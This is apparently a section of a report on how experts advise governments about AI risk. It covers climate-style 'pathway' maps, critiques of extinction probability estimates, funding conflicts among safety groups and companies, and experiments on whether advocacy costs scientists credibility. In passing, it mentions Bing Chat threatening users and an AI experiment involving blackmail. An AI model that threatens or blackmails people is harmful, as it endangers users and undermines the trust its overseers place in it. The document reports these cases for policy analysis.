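The most developed alternative comes from climate policy, where *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) compares advisers to cartographers who map possible policies for politicians to navigate. Each pathway on the map includes a goal, the measures that might achieve it, their practical consequences, and the values and uncertain assumptions involved.

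The model draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people cannot judge a goal separately from the means of reaching it. Suppose governments want to limit global warming to two degrees as cheaply as possible, and use carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. These measures encourage farmers to grow crops for fuel, which may raise food prices, and clearing land for the crops may release more greenhouse gases. Governments then have to add food security to their goals, and people might even reconsider the two-degree target. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments* also mentions energy security and the fight against poverty as goals that could change the conclusion. Because consequences can change the goals, Edenhofer and Kowarsch think their model goes further than Pielke's broker in a similar direction.

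An assessment of this kind begins with researchers and the people affected defining the problem together. If they can't agree, the researchers explore rival definitions. The researchers then work out the consequences of several pathways that represent opposing political views. The public debates the results and politicians decide. Once a policy is in force, researchers find out what effects it had and revise their map of the pathways.

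Part of a map for AI might look like this:

| Pathway | What it puts first | Consequence that might change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of the most powerful models | Avoiding disaster, even at a high price | Patients wait longer for new treatments |
| License developers | Reducing the risk while keeping most of the benefits | Only a few large companies can afford a licence, which concentrates power |
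| Continue development and strengthen defences | Early benefits and a lead over rival countries | Attackers' abilities grow faster than the defences |

An official who favoured licensing only to prevent disaster might see the middle row, start to worry about concentrated power too, and ask for a version with cheap licences for small developers. A broker's table of conditional forecasts could supply the numbers for such a map, but it might have no column for concentrated power if nobody had listed that as a concern at the start.

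Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote Schattschneider's warning themselves. To limit the mapmakers' power, they would involve policymakers and other interested groups in choosing which pathways to study. This spreads the power without removing it, because someone still has to choose the groups. Open invitations can also leave out important views. People who forecast catastrophe seem to have submitted little to the United Nations' consultation on AI, so a map based on its submissions would hardly have shown the danger of an AI takeover.

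Edenhofer and Kowarsch say the model already guided the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions to some extent. The group's 2014 report explored the implications of several levels of ambition without choosing one, in keeping with the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch call the work "immense and time-consuming" and expect resistance from governments that don't want anyone to evaluate their policies.

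Time is the greater obstacle for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, a map that took three years to draw would describe systems twelve doublings out of date. AI advisers would need smaller maps they could redraw every few months, with less opportunity to consult the public each time. They would also have less to learn from past policies. Edenhofer and Kowarsch complain that researchers poorly understand the effects of climate policies already in force, and most laws on advanced AI are much newer.

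## The charge that risk estimates are disguised advocacy

Some critics think that people who estimate the chance of human extinction from AI have no evidence comparable to the slides a pathologist uses to judge borderline tumours. They conclude that a forecaster who gives a government such an estimate is mostly expressing a political view. If the critics are right, the estimate is in effect stealth advocacy, a policy argument that passes for science, even when the forecaster means well.

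### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most careful version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence. They think a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

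Forecasters usually rely on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

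A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Some AI forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

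That leaves personal judgment, and expert judgments vary enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these chances of extinction from AI by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

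Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who knows the same but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, each would need to answer about a hundred million before the first had a 95% chance of scoring higher under a common scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

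That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1% had been right every time, the chance of this would be only:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

An organiser who asked only about rare events would soon have reason to suspect exaggeration. But 300 events that resemble extinction from AI are much harder to find, and someone who is good at judging the risk of volcanic eruptions or coups may be no good at judging the risk from superintelligence. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a bigger obstacle than the mathematics of scoring.

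Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that governments owe people reasons, and that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a minister bans the release of AI models that anyone can download, the people who wanted to use them deserve an explanation, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% isn't one. Officials may also misread the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret just as vaguely. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for estimates about a thousand times lower.

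Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer developments, such as AI's effects on the economy, and want every forecast to come with an explanation of its method and evidence. They do not accuse forecasters of bad faith or ask them to stop publishing. Even if their argument is entirely right, it shows only that officials should give extinction estimates little weight. A forecaster who says "I would guess 10%, but I can't prove it and good forecasters put it below 1%" is not disguising anything. The argument counts as a charge of stealth advocacy only against forecasters who let people mistake a guess for a measurement.

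### Ignoring an estimate is also a decision

An official who disregards a weak estimate still has to adopt or reject the policy. Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable and are useful alongside scenarios and other tools.

The tournament's results show how even very uncertain estimates can help. Take the earlier example of a precaution that removes the danger completely, for an official who values avoiding extinction at 1,000 units:

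| Cost of the precaution | Worthwhile if the risk exceeds | At the superforecasters' 0.38% | At the AI experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | adopt | adopt |
| 10 | 1% | reject | adopt |
| 40 | 4% | reject | reject |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight but lead to the same decision in two cases out of three. An official who rejects the cheapest precaution because nobody can know the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, which is also a guess.

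However, the table depends heavily on the 1,000 units. Some people think extinction is almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. If the official valued avoiding it at a million units, even the superforecasters' figure would justify all three precautions, and a figure a hundred times smaller would still justify the two cheapest. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. A forecaster who reasons this way should tell officials so, because the recommendation then depends on the value of future lives and hardly at all on the forecast.

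Narayanan and Kapoor confidently claim in their own essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Part of an answer is in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of justifying their estimates. This is a reasonable political principle, but someone who cares more about safety than about freedom to develop AI could put the burden on the developers. The sceptics' position therefore depends on a value judgment too.

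### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

Narayanan and Kapoor have since written more about what governments should do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They still reject probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy, but they are more precise about the kind of uncertainty involved. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements could settle which. In the same way, they argue, research could show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero.

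Until then, they want governments to choose policies that will help, or at least do no harm, whether or not their view of AI is right. Examples include more research on risks, transparency requirements for developers, whistleblower protection and compulsory reports of serious incidents. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting the number of people who have powerful AI, for example through licences. They would rather promote competition and openly available models. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Although they recommend policies, they also tell officials what could go wrong if their own view is mistaken, as Pielke would expect of an honest broker.

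The sceptics share some ground with the forecasters they criticise. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* that the two camps largely agree on what AI will be able to do in the near term and on which policies matter most. The paper also predicts that AI systems will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Sceptics therefore make forecasts too, and this one is specific enough to be proved wrong.

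By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were writing more about the downsides of government power than about probabilities. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that AI will help attackers and expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They consider a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification needs to be. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

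The essay's main practical claim is that nonproliferation would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. This is a forecast of what a policy would achieve, and the essay gives reasons that an official can check. But a few months may matter a good deal to a hospital that needs to repair its software, and the essay accepts that limits on access might help in the short run.

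### When asking for evidence causes delay

Demanding better evidence can also be a form of advocacy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries facing regulation have often tried to delay it by calling for more research. They quote three statements that the science was too uncertain to justify action. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another from a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990. Members of Congress wrote the third in 2024, in a letter against a California AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed.

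The statements do sound alike, but a justified request for evidence would sound the same. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas no official body has reached a comparable finding about extinction from AI. The comparison with tobacco therefore shows that people can misuse requests for evidence, but not that they are doing so now.

Casper and colleagues have a better argument about who holds the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. If a government refuses to require such reports until someone proves that AI is dangerous, companies can withhold the records that might prove it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a system may work well for years before it fails badly. The space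 shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

This argument supports laws that produce evidence, and Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for such laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also want what they call "evidence-seeking policies", so the two sides agree on this point. The argument gives much weaker support to a halt in AI development, which would require a different kind of evidence.

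The views of Casper and colleagues also matter to readers. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that their co-author Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. This suggests that he wants governments to do more than collect evidence, but it doesn't weaken the argument about Bing Chat, which readers can assess for themselves.

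### Who gains from which forecast

Some people who call for evidence also have money at stake. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not list the business interests of five of its seventeen authors. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name them. The 2026 essay, by contrast, ends by disclosing that Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which makes open-source software, so readers can take this into account when he argues against restricting open models.

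Company executives who forecast disaster face the opposite suspicion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the risk for that reason would be dangerous.

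It is hard to say whether a frightening forecast helps or hurts an AI executive's interests. It can make a product sound powerful, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It may also scare off customers and investors, or lead to rules that hurt the whole industry. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Two months later the company was selling shares to the public, according to Zvi's *AI #195* (2026). Few companies would advertise a share sale with such a forecast, although some investors might take it as a sign that the technology is highly capable.

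Safety groups also have wealthy backers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Their grants helped train people who now work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute's fellows advise congressional offices and federal agencies on technology, and a senator may not know who originally funded an adviser's post.

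More recently, safety groups have started to pay for publicity. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce videos and other material on AI safety, and the campaign group ControlAI sponsors popular YouTube channels. One video-maker said at a training event that his film about an AI experiment had failed until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he took from a detail deep in the research paper. The film then reached 10 million views. This is advocacy, and people who see only the title may take the film for a report of the research.

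Opponents of these groups also have interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to run AI policy at the White House, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI, and has since launched his own political fund. Other funds, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would benefit Anthropic. The investments of the safety groups' donors make that accusation fair to raise, but the funds' own backers would profit from weaker rules. Kokotajlo told the newspaper he worries instead that many people in AI safety are too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, the movement's financial ties may lead it to ask for too little.

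None of these interests shows that a claim is false, and almost everyone who knows a lot about AI has worked for a company, accepted a grant or publicly taken a side.

### What a reader can learn from Epoch AI's disclosures

Epoch AI doesn't recommend policy, and it publishes more about its finances than most organisations in the field. Its list of large donations includes nine from Coefficient Giving, totalling about $47.8 million since 2022. This is roughly 96% of the money from donations for which Epoch AI gives amounts. The largest, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026.

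Epoch AI's clients include AI companies and investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia, but it doesn't state how much each client paid. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, and says gains would give it more to spend if AI turns out to matter most. This makes sense as insurance, but it also means Epoch AI might lose money if a law slowed the industry. Readers can't tell how much, because the page doesn't name the shares or give their value.

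OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI models. During development, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the test. In 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have told all the contributors about the funding, and that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' results. For future tests, Epoch AI promised to name the funders, keep ownership and give AI companies equal access.

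The promise of equal access is probably more useful than the promise to name funders. A reader who knows that OpenAI paid for a test has a reason to doubt the scores of OpenAI's models but no way to correct them. If rival companies can use the test on the same terms, OpenAI has no special advantage.

Disclosure also can't show what a donor wanted or received. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, gave Epoch AI its largest grant more than a year after some Epoch staff left to found a company that aims to automate work. This suggests that the donor doesn't insist on agreement. But an organisation that depends so heavily on one donor has reason to study subjects the donor cares about, and outsiders can't see which projects it decided not to propose.

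### What witnesses have to disclose to Congress

Under Rule XI of the US House of Representatives, witnesses who do not represent a government must attach a CV to their written statement. They must also list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent have received in the past 36 months in connection with the subject of the hearing. They must say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in that subject. The committee publishes the answers.

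The rule mainly covers public money, but most of the money in disputes over AI is private. If Epoch AI's director testified on a subject the organisation had studied for the British government, he would have to disclose any recent payments for that work. He would not have to disclose the $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, fees from OpenAI or the organisation's AI shares. In answering the question about directors and advisers, a witness would have to disclose a seat on an AI company's board, but not shares in the company.

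The rule also does not apply to the Senate, where Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and Painter testified in September 2026. A committee in either chamber could ask every witness for their main sources of income, related investments and largest donors over the past three years.

### What 2,664 public comments can show

Federal agencies often invite written comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) used these comments to study which groups supply evidence on AI. The researchers selected 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) from 10 agencies. The dockets had received 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and some other material.

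An AI model extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers compared a sample of its work with their own. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites. The results below show how many sources each kind of commenter cited, compared with a business that wrote a comment of the same length. The last column gives the role in Pielke's scheme that Tran and colleagues think the commenters resemble:

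| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | Close to science arbiter |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | Honest broker |
| Government body | 2.2 | Close to science arbiter |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | Issue advocate |
| Business | 1 | Issue advocate |
| Individual | 0.6 | None |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments, though companies can also influence officials through lobbying and private meetings.

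The researchers also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 averaged about 55 self-citations each, compared with about four for the others who cited themselves. No single sector was responsible, as the 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

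These counts are useful, but they don't support the labels. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies each comment supported, and Pielke's distinction between brokers and advocates depends on that. Suppose a campaign group cites forty sources in favour of one licensing law, while a company compares three possible laws in a short letter and cites nothing. The campaign group would look like a broker and the company like an advocate by the study's measures, but under Pielke's definitions the group would be the advocate and the company the broker.

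Self-citation is also hard to interpret. If METR sent an agency its own measurements of how long a task AI can complete, it would be citing itself, but those measurements might be the best available. It would be a problem if METR left out contrary findings by others, but counting self-citations wouldn't detect that omission.

Some details of the study also need care. Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but by their figures about 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses did have the highest share of self-citations to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. The system that classified organisations was right for 84% of a test sample, though the researchers then kept only its more confident answers. Their main model of evidence types covers 26 dockets, so some of the study's 40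 may have contributed no comments to it.

To identify brokers, researchers would have to examine the policy options in each comment. They could count the options and check whether the commenter mentions evidence against the one they prefer. They could also separate AI forecasters from other commenters, which this study did not do.

### Signs of stealth advocacy

A reader can make the same checks on a single piece of advice. Imagine that an expert tells a committee:

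> The evidence shows a 10% risk of extinction from AI, so Congress must license developers.

An open advocate could make the same case like this:

> I put the risk at about 10%. That is my own judgment, and many good forecasters put it below 1%. I favour licensing because I would accept slower progress in return for more safety. Most of my institute's money comes from a donor who also campaigns for licensing.

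The second statement is less dramatic, but the committee can see where the forecast ends and the expert's preferences begin. Several signs should make a reader suspect the first kind:

- The expert says that the evidence "requires" a policy and doesn't mention the goal or level of risk that makes it necessary. A journalist may have cut the condition, so it is worth looking up the original.
- The expert gives a precise figure but no method, and ignores well-known estimates that are far higher or lower.
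- The standard of proof changes with the conclusion. Someone may demand measured harm before regulating AI but treat the harm from regulation as obvious, or the reverse.
- The expert compares the favoured policy with doing nothing, although cheaper measures are available.
- A relevant employer, donor or investment comes to light only when somebody asks. *The current bottleneck is political will* does the opposite: its author runs a think tank that would benefit from his advice, and tells readers near the start to "discount accordingly".

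None of these signs proves an intention to mislead, since people forget to state assumptions that everyone around them shares. An official can often learn more by asking what estimate would make the expert drop the recommendation. Suppose a law would halve the risk of a disaster, avoiding the disaster is worth 1,000 units, and the law costs 40 units. The law is worth adopting only if the original risk is above 8%. An expert who accepts those values and would drop the law if the risk were 5% is relying on the forecast, but one who would want it whether the risk were 5%, 1% or 0.01% must have other reasons, and the official should ask for those instead.

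## Whether open advocacy costs an expert credibility

Officials may trust a forecaster less once the forecaster openly asks for a particular law. Many scientists stay out of policy debates because they fear this loss of trust, and the risk is a common argument for acting as an honest broker. Researchers have tested whether advocacy lowers credibility by showing people a scientist's statement, with or without a recommendation, and asking how credible the scientist seems.

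Most people approve of advocacy in general terms. For *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany, according to a Scientific American article by one of the researchers. Roughly seven in ten in each country thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) report in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* that these respondents considered a hypothetical scientist who did so less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. They also thought such a scientist was acting more in society's interest.

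Seeming less objective could still hurt a forecaster. An official might consider a forecaster honest but still discount the forecast, in case the forecaster's support for a law has influenced it. People are also poor judges of how they would react to a hypothetical situation, so experiments that show each person only one version of a statement are better evidence.

### Popular and unpopular recommendations

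In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist called Dr Dave Wilson. They showed 1,235 Americans his biography and a single Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post:

- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and effects of climate change
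- the pros and cons of several climate policies
- a general call for action
- support for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power stations
- support for more nuclear power stations

Wilson lost credibility only when he backed nuclear power. The post about pros and cons is the closest thing to an honest broker's advice in any of the experiments described here, and it made him no more credible than the general call for action did. One of the researchers points out some limits of the experiment in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation. Participants never saw the interview itself, in which Wilson would have argued for the policy at length. They also rated all six posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test partisan statements. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people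 did, whether or not he advocated anything.

One unpopular policy can't show whether unpopularity was the cause, so several of the same researchers used Wilson again in a larger experiment with 2,453 Americans. In *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), he appeared in a newspaper article on one of four subjects. He either only described a danger or also called for a law, which was either milder or more controversial. For flu, the milder law required notices about hand-washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the more controversial one required every American to have a flu jab each year.

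The table shows how each recommendation changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the data without changing the overall conclusions. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Subject | Milder law | More controversial law |
|---|---|---|
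| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 |

Recommendations raised Wilson's credibility in three cases and lowered it in one. Compulsory vaccination was the most controversial of the eight proposals, and the strict law on severe weather was the least controversial of the four strict ones. But participants found the strict climate law almost as controversial as compulsory vaccination, and recommending it did not lower Wilson's credibility, so controversy is only part of the explanation.

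Beall and colleagues also asked what people thought Wilson's motives were. Every recommendation made people more likely to think he was trying to persuade them, but those who thought so did not find him less credible. When he called for compulsory vaccination, people became less likely to think he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to attribute his article to his political views. On all four subjects, people who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible. They may have credited him with good motives because they already found him credible, so these answers don't prove that perceived motives affected his credibility. The credibility scale also had a minor fault, with eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7.

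A recommendation on a divisive subject can also make almost no difference to credibility. In September 2022, Agley, Xiao and colleagues, in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, showed 1,526 Americans a social media post about a study of face masks and COVID-19. Half saw only the findings, and the rest also saw the study's recommendation that everyone in the United States should start wearing masks immediately. Average credibility was 4.96 out of 7 with the recommendation and 4.87 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had expected the recommendation to reduce trust, but none of their four other measures of trust changed significantly either. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect as small as about a seventh of a standard deviation.

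An average can hide opposite reactions, however. On one of the five measures, trust in scientific information from the post's author, the effect of the recommendation depended on people's politics. If 0 means very liberal and 10 very conservative, the published figures imply this change on a seven-point scale:

0.26 − (0.05 × political score)

The recommendation raised trust by 0.26 points among the most liberal people and lowered it by 0.24 among the most conservative. This may be due to chance, since five tests could produce at least one result this strong as much as 18% of the time without any real effect. The direction is plausible, though, and a forecaster who needs votes from both parties should care more about these two figures than about the average. Agley and colleagues tested only one exposure to one post, so their study doesn't show how years of recommendations would affect trust.

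### When an expert claims that science proves the policy

An expert can make the same recommendation modestly or as if the evidence left no choice. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) tested the difference. An "epistocrat" is an expert who treats scientific knowledge as settling a political question. They used three German disputes, each with almost 2,000 participants: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights to limit climate change, and shooting wolves in residential areas.

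Participants first stated their own policy preferences, then read a short news item in which a scientist described research and gave advice. Post and Bienzeisler varied the direction of the advice and its style. In the version that favoured open schools, for example, a professor of adolescent psychiatry reported that young people were suffering in lockdown. As an epistocrat, he said there was "no doubt" that schools should stay open, and that politicians must listen to the science. As a broker, he saw good reasons to keep schools open, but pointed out that people were still getting infected and that society should openly discuss how to weigh these problems. The paragraph about his findings was the same in both styles.

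Participants then rated the scientist on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence. The table shows how much more they trusted the broker than the epistocrat. "Opponents" are people whose views were one standard deviation from the average in the direction opposed to the advice.

| Advice | Everyone (points on a seven-point scale) | Opponents (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.76 |
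| Ban domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shoot wolves | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Protect wolves | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Open schools | 0.03, not significant | 0.26 |
| Close schools | 0.15, not significant | not significant |

Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium, so the gains among opponents were substantial for a change of a few sentences. In the disputes over flights and wolves, switching from epistocrat to broker raised readers' trust about as much as being one or two steps closer to the scientist's position on a seven-point scale. The scientist's wording mostly made no difference to the trust of people who already agreed with him. However, people who wanted schools open trusted the broker slightly less, perhaps because they had hoped for firmer support.

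The effects in the school dispute were smaller. Post and Bienzeisler suggest that, after a year of heavy news coverage, people had already decided whom to trust. If they are right, a forecaster's style may matter most before a dispute becomes familiar.

The expert's style also affected trust in the research itself. In the disputes over flights and wolves, people who read the epistocrat trusted the evidence 0.33 to 0.52 points less, although everyone had read the same account of it. A forecaster who tells a committee that a forecast proves the need for a licensing law may therefore make opponents of licensing doubt the forecast too.

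Post and Bienzeisler's experiment shows that a modest advocate did better than one who overclaimed. The paper's title calls him an honest broker, but he always favoured one option, so he is not one in Pielke's sense. He resembles an open issue advocate who admits that other people's concerns count too. Nobody read a neutral list of options or the findings without any advice, so the experiment can't show whether he would have earned more trust by recommending nothing.

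The two versions also differed in tone, because the epistocrat scolded politicians for ignoring studies. Some readers may have disliked his rudeness. Post and Bienzeisler examined this possibility in the wolf dispute and found that the effect on trust was mostly or entirely explained by the impression that the article invited a public debate, although they did not measure rudeness directly.

They also did not measure whether the scientist changed anyone's mind about the policy. They mention an international study of COVID-19 vaccines in which openness about side effects and about the lack of long-term research increased trust in the authorities but made people less willing to be vaccinated. An advocate may face a similar choice between being trusted and getting a law passed. Someone who expects to advise governments for years has more to gain from trust than someone promoting a single bill.

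### The scientist who dug up his garden

In January 2025, Van Sebille and colleagues surveyed Dutch adults to compare two versions of an article on the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. They analysed 996 responses. In the more neutral version, a fictional professor explained that greener gardens would make cities cooler and reduce flooding. In the other, he added, "get rid of those garden tiles!", and said that the government should do more to encourage greener gardens, perhaps with financial aid.

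The researchers had predicted no difference in credibility, but the advocate scored higher. From their figures, the gap works out to about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect. It came mainly from warmer ratings of his character, especially his sensitivity. Participants found him no more or less trustworthy or competent. Half of them saw a bar chart and half saw a photograph, but this made no significant difference.

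The advocate's text did more than recommend a policy. He also said he had recently removed the tiles from his own garden and built a feature to collect rainwater, and he acknowledged that the effect of climate policy is hard to calculate. Any of these additions might have raised his credibility. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted climate scientists much less if they believed the scientists had a large carbon footprint, so seeing the expert follow his own advice could explain much of the gain. The advocate's version was also 94 words longer and read more like a story.

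The comparison text was not entirely neutral either, because both versions had the headline "Removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for climate", which comes close to a recommendation. Fewer than 40% of the people who read the advocate's version agreed that the author's personal views had shaped it. The experiment may therefore have compared mild advocacy with a text that was only slightly more neutral.

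Plants are an uncontroversial subject, and almost everyone rated the professor highly in both versions, leaving little room for improvement. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with a more controversial subject. Even with plants, people who cared less about climate change found the advocate slightly less credible than the neutral professor, while those who cared more found him slightly more credible. That difference was statistically significant and matches the pattern Agley and colleagues found with masks.

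Although readers found the advocate more credible, they were generally no more likely to feel called to do something about their gardens than readers of the neutral text. People with mostly tiled gardens seemed more willing to act after reading the neutral text, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Endorsing a candidate

Experiments on party politics have found the largest losses of trust. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some participants about the endorsement. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reports that this group had about 2,000 people and that another 2,000, the controls, read about the journal's new design instead.

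*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden greatly reduced trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters. When Zhang offered them articles from the journal on how well vaccines work, far fewer asked for one. This result is more convincing than a rating on a scale because people turned down information that could have affected their health. Biden's supporters trusted *Nature* only slightly more, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

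Zhang also found that Trump's supporters trusted scientists in general less. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed his data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists in general. Newer experiments support Zhang's broader finding. For *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026), Syropoulos and colleagues showed 6,281 people descriptions of scientific journals with or without extracts from their 2020 and 2024 endorsements. The extracts reduced trust in science among moderates as well as conservatives.

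Individual scientists also lose credibility when they reveal a party allegiance. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics, using real Twitter posts to signal each academic's politics. Repeating the experiment with another 2,000 people produced the same main results. The table compares each kind of academic with a politically neutral one.

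| Academic's posts | Loss of credibility | Drop in willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |

These averages depend on the respondents' party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally and Republican academics less, while Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican academics. A forecaster who signals a party therefore loses trust among some listeners but may keep or even gain it among others.

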